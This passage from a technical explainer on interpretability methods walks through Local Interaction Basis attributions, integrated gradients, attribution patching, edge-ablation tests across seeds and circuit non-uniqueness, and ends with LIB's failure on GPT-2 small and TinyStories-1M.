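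Apollo Research raises this problem and says it has no principled way to pick a baseline. The commenter also objects that nobody should care about the gradient at the baseline, whether the baseline is zero or the mean. There is a similar debate about image classifiers, where the baseline stands for a missing input. According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), every choice of baseline carries its own implicit assumptions.

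LIB's choice lies between the two. It subtracts the average from each feature but keeps the constant, and its path scales everything, including the constant, down to zero. In the example, the centred feature is x − 0.5c, and the neuron becomes ReLU(2(x − 0.5c)) because the average and the bias happen to cancel.

| Treatment at x = 1 | x | Constant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias left in the layer | 1 | – | 1 |
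| Bias folded in | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Bias folded in and x centred | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show the same path, but the average part of x now counts towards the constant. Researchers who compare attributions from two programs should first check that both fold and centre in the same way.

### When one gradient is enough

Averaging over a path usually means computing many gradients. A ReLU layer with folded biases needs only one, because scaling its whole input by a positive number scales its output by the same number:

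$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W\alpha f) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wf)$$

No neuron switches on or off along the path, so the gradient at $\alpha = 1$ equals the average gradient. Without folding, the two can differ. For ReLU(2x − 1) at x = 1, the gradient at $\alpha = 1$ is 2, but the average is 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the shortcut as valid for activation functions that act on each entry separately, such as ReLU. The condition is stricter than that, since the function must also scale with its input. GELU acts on each entry separately but doesn't scale. They call the shortcut a good approximation for GELU and use it throughout. It is good for large positive inputs and poor near zero:

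| Input to GELU | Output | Estimate from one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.996 | 3.036 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.083 |

The sign is wrong in the last row. The values are small, but a layer with thousands of slightly negative neurons could accumulate many such errors.

Attention is harder because its input affects the queries, keys and values. Each attention score is the product of a query and a key, so scaling the layer's input by $\alpha$ multiplies the scores by $\alpha^2$ and the values by $\alpha$. At the start of the path, where $\alpha = 0$, all scores are zero and the head attends equally to every token. If there are two tokens with final scores of 2 and 1, the head puts 73% of its attention on the first token at $\alpha = 1$, 56% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50% at $\alpha = 0$.

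Suppose the first token carries the value 1 and the second carries 0, so the head's output is 0.731. Attributions computed from the single gradient at full strength add up to 1.124, which is 54% too high. A trapezoidal sum samples the path at equal steps and gives the two end points half weight. Its total is 0.749 with three points and 0.735 with five.

The integral is especially useful for a saturated head, such as an induction head. If the two attention scores are 5 apart, the same head outputs 0.993. A single gradient assigns only 0.07 of this to the queries and keys. The integral assigns them 0.23 because it includes the part of the path before attention concentrates on one token. The value still gets about three quarters of the credit, and the result depends on starting from equal attention, which may never occur in the trained head.

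Bushnaq and colleagues' pseudocode includes the trapezoidal sum, with an adjustable step size. Their description gives no step size for attention, and they justify the one-gradient shortcut only for functions such as ReLU and GELU. Users of the code should therefore look up the setting for attention and check the result. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, a general attribution library, describes a suitable check. The attributions must add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline, and any discrepancy is numerical error. For the head above, this error is 0.018 with three points and 0.004 with five.

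Layer normalisation has the same problem in its split form, where the variance is a separate feature. Dividing an entry by the square root of the variance gives a result that grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so a single gradient accounts for only half of the output. The exact integral attributes twice the output to the entry and $-1$ times the output to the variance. The gradient is also very large near $\alpha = 0$, where a coarse trapezoidal sum can be very inaccurate.

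### How LIB chooses its axes

LIB looks for axes that describe what the next layer uses. It computes them before the edges, from the following steps at each cut:

1. Subtract each activation's average over the data.
2. Rotate to the principal components.
3. Drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest so that each has a variance of 1.
4. Compute the Jacobian on every input. This is the table of gradients of each feature at the next cut with respect to each rescaled direction.
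5. Stack the Jacobians from all inputs and find their right singular vectors, which are the directions to which the next cut responds most strongly. Rotate to these directions.
6. Drop directions to which the next cut doesn't respond, and multiply each of the others by its singular value, which measures the strength of the response.

Together, these steps form one matrix:

$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^{+}\, U H f$$

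The matrices are applied from right to left. $H$ centres the activations, $U$ rotates them to the principal components, and $(D^{1/2})^{+}$ rescales them and drops the empty directions. $V$ then rotates them again, and $\Lambda^{1/2}$ scales them using the singular values. Neither rotation acts on the constant. One formula in the paper's appendix swaps $V$ and $\Lambda^{1/2}$, but the final scaling has to come after the rotation, as in the pseudocode.

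In practice, the code never builds the full stack of Jacobians, which would have one row for every combination of input and next-layer feature. It adds up their products in a small square matrix with the same singular vectors:

$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x}\sum_i J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ij'}(x)$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of inputs.

The effect is easiest to see with three independent directions. Suppose the second and third feed separate, equally important features at the next cut.

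| Direction | Standard deviation | Weight into the next layer | Rank in PCA | Scale in LIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 1 | Dropped |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 50 | 3 | 5 |

PCA puts the unused direction first. After the rescaling in step 3, a direction's gradient measures how much the next layer changes when that direction varies by a typical amount, so LIB puts the third direction first.

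The axes at one cut depend on the axes at the next, so the algorithm works backwards from the last cut. There it uses only centring and rotation to principal components, without rescaling. At the cut before, it finds the directions that affect those components, and it repeats this step at each earlier cut down to the embedding. A feature that strongly affects the next layer gets a large scale, so directions that feed it count for more at the cut before.

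The second rotation is also meant to leave few strong connections between neighbouring layers. Bushnaq and colleagues say that singular vectors give the sparsest connections for a single input, but they call their choice for a whole dataset a guess and haven't proved that it is best. They also tried a global version, which measures each direction's effect on the final layer instead of the next one. It gave similar results but took more computation.

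The code computes an edge between LIB features by scaling the features by $\alpha$, converting them back to the original coordinates, running the layer, and converting the output to the next cut's axes. *rib (LIB)* offers four formulas for the basis and two for the edges. It describes the combination above as "most up-to-date and possibly correct" and warns that an older pair of formulas has known counterexamples.

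### Averaging over inputs and tokens

Each attribution so far is for one input, but the graph needs one number per edge for the whole dataset. A plain average would let positive and negative attributions cancel, so Bushnaq and colleagues take the root mean square (RMS). They square the attributions, average the squares and take the square root. If an edge has attributions of 2 and −2 on two inputs, their average is 0 and their RMS is 2.

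The RMS also gives extra weight to rare, large effects. An edge with an attribution of 10 on one input in a hundred, and zero on the rest, gets the same score, 1, as an edge with an attribution of 1 on every input. Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. Apollo Research uses the scores to find modules, and wants to keep rare but important connections. It concedes that the averaged scores no longer have completeness, but says it knows of no case where an obviously important feature got a score of zero with a good choice of axes.

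Another commenter suggested studying single inputs, since averaging can hide mechanisms that appear only in some cases. The reply was that on one input, the only direction that matters is the direction of the activation vector. Every input would then have its own feature, and nobody could see which directions the network reuses.

In a transformer, each feature also has a value at every token position. For $T$ positions, the full formula is

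$$E_{ij} = \left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|\,T}\sum_{x}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{(i,s),(j,t)}(x)\Big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where $A_{(i,s),(j,t)}$ is the influence of feature $j$ at position $t$ on feature $i$ at position $s$. Output positions can't cancel each other, because the formula squares each one separately. Input positions can, because it adds them up before squaring.

This can happen in the addition model. An embedding feature that follows a wave has one value for x and another for y. If the two contribute 3 and −3 to a feature after attention, the edge gets a score of zero on that input. Over all pairs of numbers, the waves take every combination of values, so the edge still gets a clear score, but this isn't guaranteed in a language model. The published code stores the sum of squares without taking the final square root, so its edge values differ from those in the paper's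 formula.

### Random signs instead of every pair of positions

The inner sum requires gradients from every output position to every input position, so the amount of computation is proportional to $T^2$. The addition model has three input positions and one output position, so this adds little computation. For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, which have about a million pairs of positions.

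They avoid this with a technique from physics called stochastic sources. For each input, the researcher gives every output position a random sign, +1 or −1, adds up the signed outputs and computes one gradient for the total. Squaring the result gives an estimate of the sum of the squared attributions. Suppose the attributions at two output positions are 3 and 1, whose squares add up to 10. If the signs match, the total is 4 or −4 and its square is 16; if they differ, the total is 2 or −2 and its square is 4. Both cases are equally likely, so the estimate is 10 on average.

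With $R$ sets of random signs per input, the amount of computation is proportional to $RT$ instead of $T^2$. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to both $R$ and the number of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues used $R = 1$ in all their experiments and recommend using any extra computing time on new inputs, because each one adds both new data and new signs. They report that the error in attention layers was typically small compared with the error from using limited data.

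For MLP layers, the paper treats a single set of signs as exact because an MLP doesn't connect different positions. This is true when computing the axes, where each input position keeps its own term and its sign squares to 1, but not for the edge formula as printed, which adds up the positions before squaring. The example with 3 and 1 could also come from an MLP, and one set of signs would then give 16 or 4 instead of 10. MLP edges in a language model therefore also need enough inputs to average out the noise.

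Bushnaq and colleagues tried using random signs for the features at the next cut as well as for the positions, but the error was large even with as many sets of signs as there were features.

### How attribution patching differs

LIB's edges represent how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Attribution patching instead estimates how the final output would change if an edge's value were replaced with its value on a corrupted input.

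Attribution patching assigns exactly zero to the fixed vector $r_0$ at the "=" position of the addition model, because the vector never changes between inputs. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline do give it an attribution, because the MLP depends on it. In LIB's centred coordinates, this attribution goes to the constant.

Researchers call the version with integrated gradients EAP-IG, where EAP stands for edge attribution patching. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its formula for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$:

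$$s(u \to v) = (a_u - a_u')^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\bigg|_{z_v' + \frac{k}{m}(z_v - z_v')}$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean input, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and a prime marks the corrupted values. The path runs from the corrupted input to the clean one, so no zero baseline is needed. The plain estimate is zero for the ReLU neuron that receives −1 on the clean input and 2 on the corrupted one. With five steps of EAP-IG, the neuron is active at three of the five points, which gives an estimated activation difference of 1.8, close to the true 2.

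The scores of all edges into one component sum to the effect of replacing that component's whole input, apart from numerical error. Summing the scores of all edges in the graph would count the same influence repeatedly.

EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model. Each step moves the clean input in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted input. This is meant to avoid regions where gradients are saturated. EAP-GP takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps.

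| Method | What the number measures | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients between layers | How much one feature contributes to a feature at the next cut | One gradient per next-layer feature and step on the path, for each set of signs | Depends on the baseline and on how biases are folded |
| Attribution patching on edges | Estimated effect on the output of swapping one edge | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges | Fails where gradients are zero or change quickly |
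| EAP-IG | The same, with an averaged gradient | About $m$ times as many gradients | Depends on the corrupted input |
| EAP-GP | The same, along an adaptive path | About twice EAP-IG | Depends on the corrupted input |
| ACDC | Actual effect of removing an edge | One forward pass per candidate edge | Slow on large graphs |

In the discussion under Apollo Research's post, a defender of integrated gradients argues that they take less compute than ablation for a full graph. With $d$ features per layer, measuring how each of the $d^2$ edges affects the loss takes $d^2$ forward passes, while integrated gradients need about $d$ backward passes per step. But if the researcher only wants to know how one layer affects the next, $d$ forward passes are enough, since each pass with one feature removed gives the change in every feature of the next layer. For the MLP of the addition model, removing each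 of the 129 inputs in turn takes less compute than computing 641 gradients.

### What recent evaluations found

Attribution patching usually sums scores over all token positions, which is a serious source of error. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, once allowing positive and negative scores at different positions to cancel and once preventing it. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different subsets of the data.

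The opposite error was about as common. An edge with small effects at many positions can outrank an edge with one large effect. Switching the ranking from total score to largest score at any position changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% between subsets of the data.

Haklay and colleagues therefore score each position separately. For attention, they replace one query, key or value vector with its corrupted version, recompute the head's output and multiply the change by the gradient at that output. This computes the softmax exactly and estimates only the head's later effect. Each head of the addition model would have seven such edges: three keys, three values and the query at "=". On a task about years in GPT-2 small, the new method found circuits about as faithful as the old ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

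Results also depend on the corrupted input. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier findings that different corrupted prompts for the same task lead to different circuits. In the addition model of Nanda and colleagues, for example, numbers 8 apart are neighbours at frequency 14, so corrupting 50 + 70 to 50 + 78 hardly changes the features at that frequency. Attribution patching then gives those features scores near zero, but this doesn't show that they are unused. Averaging over many corrupted inputs fixes the problem and takes little compute in a model this small.

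Zhang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need corrupted prompts. They compute gradients of the loss with respect to the weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, average them, and use singular vectors to find the directions that different prompts share. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they report results that match or beat those of attribution patching and its variants. The method ranks whole heads and MLP matrices, so it can't replace a graph of edges. It also suits modular addition poorly, because the only paraphrase of 50 + 70 is 70 + 50. To test the rankings, they still replace activations with corrupted ones.

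Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default among the 13 methods in their software, and report that it and the other two main gradient methods find very similar circuits when the data changes. The developers produced this result themselves, and a method can be stable and still be wrong. They also warn that the choice of ablation used to score a circuit can reverse the ranking of methods. EAP-IG also did well on InterpBench, which is better evidence because the circuits there are known. Neither the InterpBench comparison nor the new software includes LIB's layer-to-layer attributions, so there is no direct evidence on how they compare with EAP-IG.

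## Testing the circuit graph on several trained models

A high attribution doesn't prove that the network needs an edge, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested edges by removing them. They repeated the test on five addition models trained from different seeds.

### The edge-ablation test

Removing an edge takes more care than removing a feature, because the feature has to keep its effect on everything else. To remove the edge from feature $j$ at one cut to feature $i$ at the next, the code does the following:

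1. It runs that step of the chain with feature $j$ set to zero and saves only the resulting value of feature $i$.
2. It runs the step again with nothing changed and saves the values of all the other features.
3. It combines the two sets of values and runs the rest of the network on them.

If several edges are missing, the features at the next cut may have lost different inputs, so the code runs the step once for each distinct set of missing inputs. The next cut has 129 features, so this takes at most 129 runs.

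To measure how sparse a layer's connections are, Bushnaq and colleagues sort its edges by attribution and remove them from the smallest upwards. They use bisection to look for the fewest edges that keep accuracy on the test pairs above 99.9%, which allows at most eight wrong answers among the roughly 8,940 pairs. If accuracy holds after removing half the edges, the code removes more, and otherwise it puts some back. A layer with 129 features on each side has up to 16,641 edges, so the search needs about 14 rounds. Bisection relies on accuracy getting steadily worse as edges are removed, which isn't guaranteed.

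The test also relies on how the edges are ranked. Suppose 50 edges would be enough, but one of them has a small attribution and ranks 600th. The search has to keep all the edges ranked above it too, so it reports 600. The result is an upper limit on the number of edges needed, and it depends on both the quality of the ranking and the sparsity of the connections. If one set of axes needs fewer edges than another, the reason could be that integrated gradients rank its edges better.

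Ablation can also put the network into a state that no input produces. Both LIB and the baseline, PCA, centre their features, so setting a feature to zero replaces it with its average over the data. This is milder than zeroing a neuron, but it can still produce impossible combinations. At frequency 1, for example, the number 50 has the coordinates (−0.94, 0.35) on its circle. A feature that loses its edge from the first coordinate receives (0, 0.35), which is well inside the circle, where no number lies. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be the strange input rather than the lost information. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but say that the technique is common and seems to work in practice.

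Accuracy is a forgiving measure, too, since a graph of the addition model can lose the skip connection around the MLP and still pass.

### Results on five seeds

For seed 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, less than 1% of the possible edges in each case. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across attention in all five models. It needed fewer across the MLP in three models and more in the other two.

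If the two methods were equally good and each seed were a coin toss, LIB would win all five about 3% of the time, and at least three of five half the time. The attention result is therefore modest evidence for LIB, and the MLP result is no evidence either way. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly call the attention result tentative. They also counted how many features each model needed to stay above 99.9%. LIB tended to need slightly fewer, but this depended heavily on the seed.

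They made two further comparisons of the features themselves. First, they counted how many of the top ten features at each of three cuts follow a single frequency, meaning that one wave explains more than 90% of a feature's variation. Second, they counted, for each seed, the features between attention and the MLP that appear irrelevant because they have no outgoing edges.

| Seed | Single-frequency features, LIB | Single-frequency features, PCA | Apparently irrelevant, LIB | Apparently irrelevant, PCA |
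|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 74 | 68 | 3 | 15 |

Without seed 4, PCA has 63 single-frequency features and LIB has 61, so LIB has no consistent advantage. Counting these features is also an imperfect measure, because a good feature doesn't always have to follow one frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues expect single frequencies before attention, where mixing two of them would create terms that don't help with addition, but they see no need for single frequencies just before the unembedding.

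LIB succeeds more clearly at reducing irrelevant features. It has fewer than PCA in every model, whether PCA's total is 14, as the paper states, or 15, the sum of the features it lists. This confirms that LIB's removal of unused directions works on a trained network, but it doesn't show that the remaining features are easier to understand.

### The published graph and its modules

The graph in the paper's main text comes from the simplest of the five models, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked it. An appendix has the graphs for all five seeds, with both LIB and PCA.

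The graph's colours mark modules, which are groups of features with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest. Ideally, each module would contain one of the model's frequencies. An algorithm called Leiden finds the modules by searching for the grouping with the highest modularity score:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(w_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i,c_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \log\frac{E_{ij}}{\epsilon}$$

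Here $E_{ij}$ is the attribution of an edge, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest edge that had to be kept in the ablation test. $k$ is the total weight of the edges at a feature, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The last factor, $\delta(c_i,c_j)$, is 1 if both features are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore higher when the modules contain more connection strength than expected by chance. Because of the logarithm, an edge 100 times as strong as $\epsilon$ counts only twice as much as one 10 times as strong.

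A lower resolution $\gamma$ gives fewer, larger modules. The default is 1, which the formula printed in the paper also implies. For the published graph, Bushnaq and colleagues tuned it to 0.5, and the modules then mostly separated the model's main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. The modules in the other models were less clear, and the paper concludes that the algorithm doesn't find them reliably.

Choosing the best of several models can make a weak method look good. If a method gave clean modules in only one model in five, the best of five models would have them 67% of the time. Tuning $\gamma$ for the chosen model increases that chance further.

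On five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer and seed. A single LIB direction in each layer carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles. Setting one such direction to its average value for the image's true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

### Different networks for the same task

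Differences between seeds make it hard to find one explanation of how transformers do a task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using bracket languages. In these languages, several types of brackets must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The obvious algorithm keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last bracket still open.

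Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a pattern. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it has no effect on which brackets can come next, so its two contributions only have to cancel. If $e_{open}$ and $e_{close}$ are the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are its outputs for any two closing brackets, the condition is

$$(e_{open}-e_{close})^{\top}\, W_K^{\top} W_Q\,(q_1-q_2) = 0$$

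The expression compares attention scores. An opening bracket may get a higher score than its partner, but the difference must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Uniform attention satisfies this because all its scores are equal. A layer that attends equally to everything can therefore predict the next bracket as well as one that imitates a stack, provided a large enough MLP follows it. The proof assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, but allowing other first layers could only add solutions.

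Ordinary training also produces this variety. Wen and colleagues show attention maps from models with at least 97% accuracy, and the maps differ widely. Across many versions of the task and the architecture, accurate models typically lacked the stack pattern. Models whose attention came closer to satisfying the condition tended to generalise better, and adding a penalty for violating it improved performance on longer strings.

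Their criticism applies to methods that look at one attention head or weight matrix at a time, and they say it doesn't contradict work on whole circuits. An interaction graph includes the MLP along with attention, so it avoids the most direct form of the problem. But a graph from one seed may still describe a solution that a model trained from another seed doesn't use, just as modular-addition models can differ in how they combine their waves.

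### Several circuits in one network

Even a single network can have more than one graph that passes the ablation test. For seed 0, the global version of LIB that Bushnaq and colleagues tried needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, almost the same as the local version, although its features were not quite identical. PCA gives a third graph, which also passes once it has enough edges. The ablation test cannot determine which of the three is the right description.

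In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every subnetwork and run each one with all other neurons and connections removed. Eighty-five of these subnetworks gave the right answer every time.

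They then tried to describe each of these circuits as a series of logic gates. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For each neuron, they looked for gates whose output matched its activations. They found 45,543 valid descriptions across all the circuits, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted only if swapping values between inputs had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm, the test InterpBench uses to train its models. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

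As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The range for searches that began with circuits is an underestimate, because the larger searches covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

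These counts can't be applied directly to modular addition. XOR has four possible inputs and a yes-or-no answer, so a subnetwork can compute only 16 functions, and one in 16 would be right by chance. The addition model has 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers to each, which rules out far more candidates. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers have only three neurons each, and there are again only two possible answers.

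*Which Circuit is it?*, a LessWrong series on toy-model experiments, looks for tests to choose between such circuits. It uses an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons and again finds several subnetworks with perfect accuracy. Comparing outputs on noisy inputs, or on inputs far outside the training range such as (0, 10), didn't clearly separate the best two. Swapping activations between inputs did, but only when the test also swapped activations outside the circuit. One set of neurons then scored highest, but several versions of it with different edges all got the same score. This is a particular concern for an interaction graph, which is meant to show the edges.

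### Whether the problem occurs in language models

One reply to these results is that real models may be too constrained to have so many circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested part of this claim in language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is.

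Replacing the 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so all of them could be tested. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so.

Two subsets of neurons with no overlap can each change the answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by 5 points and each of the 12 neurons takes away 1 point. Any six neurons then change the answer, and so do the other six, even though all 12 do the same job. The data fit this explanation fairly well, since the neurons' effects were close to additive. Subsets with no overlap were also more common when the model was less sure of its answer, appearing in 13 of 15 cases below a chosen margin and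 4 of 13 above it. Yavuz picked that margin after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. An edge-ablation test also has a threshold, and which edges look necessary can depend on where it is set.

Chen and colleagues, cited by Yavuz, provide better evidence that several complete circuits can exist. They found circuits in large language models that had different structures but were all faithful on the same task. In one very sparse circuit, no single edge was essential.

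### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. A researcher who wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that allows this, even if others would work too. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Accepting any workable explanation is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model's behaviour. It is less satisfactory for testing an attribution method on a toy model, because the test is meant to show whether the method recovers the computation that the network performs.

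The edge-ablation test selects the circuit with the fewest edges, which is one way to break ties between circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks. They also ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a completely different account.

A more demanding option is to check every step of an explanation as well as its final answer. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) set out four such checks and applied them to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. By their account, the first layer reads the formula's clauses and the second tries different assignments of true and false. Two of the checks test each step separately, one for whether the described step gives the same result as the network's own, and the other for whether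 the network still answers correctly when the described step replaces it. The other two run the same tests on everything from the input up to a given step, so small errors can build up. If each of four steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as 4%.

Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' original analysis of modular addition includes evidence like the first two checks but not the last two. A researcher could add the last two to the running example by computing what the known algorithm predicts for the stream after attention, putting those values into the network and seeing whether the answers stay correct. This would rule out some wrong explanations but probably not all, since the 159 matches in the XOR network had also passed a test of their intermediate steps.

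### A checklist for testing a graph

- **Seeds.** Train at least five models and report each result by seed. Ten would be better, because a method could then lose once and still have convincing evidence in its favour. Nine or more wins out of ten would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.
- **Baseline.** Run the same test with PCA, and also with the same number of edges chosen at random. If random edges preserve accuracy nearly as well, the ranking has contributed little. Seth and colleagues include matched baselines in their circuit-analysis software.
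- **Held-out inputs.** Compute the axes and attributions on the training pairs, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for the axes. Use some of the remaining pairs to choose how many edges to keep, and the rest to measure accuracy.
- **A second type of ablation.** Repeat the test with values from other inputs in place of averages or zeros. In another experiment by Yavuz, zeroing 12 neurons cut a model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons mattered, but they carried nearly the same signal whatever the question was.
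- **Models that were not selected.** Publish the graph for every seed at the default settings. If one graph appears in the main text because it is the clearest, say so, and give any setting tuned for it.

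## Moving from the small model to a language model

After testing LIB on modular addition and image classification, Bushnaq and colleagues tried it on two language models. TinyStories-1M has 8 layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a stream of 768. LIB's features were no easier to interpret than PCA's, and most of the graph was too dense to read.

### LIB on GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

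For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the principal components from 50,000 text sequences (about 51 million tokens). LIB's second rotation took about 24 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, even with only 500 sequences (512,000 tokens).

In the edge-ablation test, which here allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, 80% to 95% of the edges in an attention or MLP layer could be removed with either LIB or PCA. But there are about 590,000 possible edges between two layers of 768 features, so between 30,000 and 120,000 would remain. The addition model with seed 0 needed fewer than 1% of its edges. In the language model, LIB needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy.

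Only the first four directions had a clear meaning, and all of them tracked position. The first marked whether a token was the first in the text, the second rose steadily with position, and the third and fourth rose and fell in waves with position. Position explained about 97% of the variation in these four directions.

Most of the other directions they examined made little sense. Feature 105 in the sixth block responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, as in "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but other examples didn't fit. Feature 109 responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of one graphics card. Bushnaq and colleagues worry that such extreme examples reflect oddities in the dataset, because the examples didn't explain the feature's weaker responses.

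In the graph, the first two position features had strong edges to most of the features after attention, which is plausible because attention often depends on position. Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't make much sense of the remaining attention and MLP edges, and they found no evidence of modules. PCA's features looked very similar to LIB's, so LIB's second rotation didn't make the features easier to interpret.

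LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, where it needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that LIB may work better on smaller models or may have benefited from more data. They used 10 million tokens for the second rotation on TinyStories-1M, or about 156,000 per dimension of the stream, compared with about 670 per dimension for GPT-2 small.

They didn't rerun GPT-2 small with more data, because even a gain as large as the one on TinyStories-1M, say from 80% of edges removed to 90%, would not have met their goals. An experiment that needs less compute could separate the two explanations. If LIB loses its advantage on TinyStories-1M with only 500 sequences, the amount of data matters. If it keeps the advantage, model size is the more likely reason.

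### Possible reasons for the failure

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that superposition causes both the puzzling examples and the dense graph. If a layer has more features than dimensions, each LIB axis would have to mix several of them. They also found the features of sparse autoencoders, which can outnumber the dimensions, easier to interpret. But that was a subjective impression, and those features could be easier to interpret just because most of them are inactive on any one input.

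The language models differed from the addition model in several other ways, and the experiment changed them all at once.

LayerNorm is unlikely to be the main cause, because the dense edges ran across attention and the MLPs, not the separate layers that held the normalisation. It could still have an indirect effect. GPT-2's residual stream is unusually large at the first token, so the direction that marks this token strongly influences the variance feature and could distort the axes. Running LIB on one of the GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm would test this, because the first token's residual stream is much smaller in those models.

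GELU may have made the graph look denser than it is. Errors in the single-gradient attributions could rank edges in the wrong order, and the ablation test would then keep more of them.

Depth could matter because LIB computes its axes backwards from the last layer, so errors could build up towards the input. If they did, LIB should do worst in the early layers. But in GPT-2 small, early layers were among those where LIB's attention edges were sparser than PCA's. This is weak evidence against depth as the cause, since early layers may be easier for other reasons.

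The small dataset could explain why LIB barely improved on PCA in GPT-2 small, but it is a poor explanation for why PCA's features were uninterpretable, because PCA used 100 times as many sequences.

Features are harder to judge in GPT-2 because its algorithm is unknown. In the addition model, a researcher can compare each feature with a set of waves over all possible inputs. In GPT-2, a feature with a precise but unfamiliar function can look meaningless. But the ablation test, which doesn't require anyone to interpret the features, also found dense connections.

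Another possibility, compatible with superposition, is that LIB's graph is dense because it overlays thousands of small circuits. Modular addition uses the same circuit on every input, while a language model uses different circuits for different texts. LIB's graph covers the whole dataset, and the ablation test removes the same edges on every input, so the graph could be dense even with the right features.

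Small models could have exposed some of these problems in advance. A researcher could add LayerNorm or GELU to the addition model, or compute LIB's axes from a few hundred pairs of numbers instead of 3,830. A small model trained on several tasks could show whether overlaid circuits make the graph dense. LIB would certainly have failed on a toy model with more features than dimensions, but that couldn't have shown whether language models also have more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues knew they might, and chose to test the simpler assumption first. LIB's failure on GPT-2 small is evidence against that assumption, but not strong evidence, because GPT-2 small differs from the small models in many other ways.

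### Decomposing weights instead of activations

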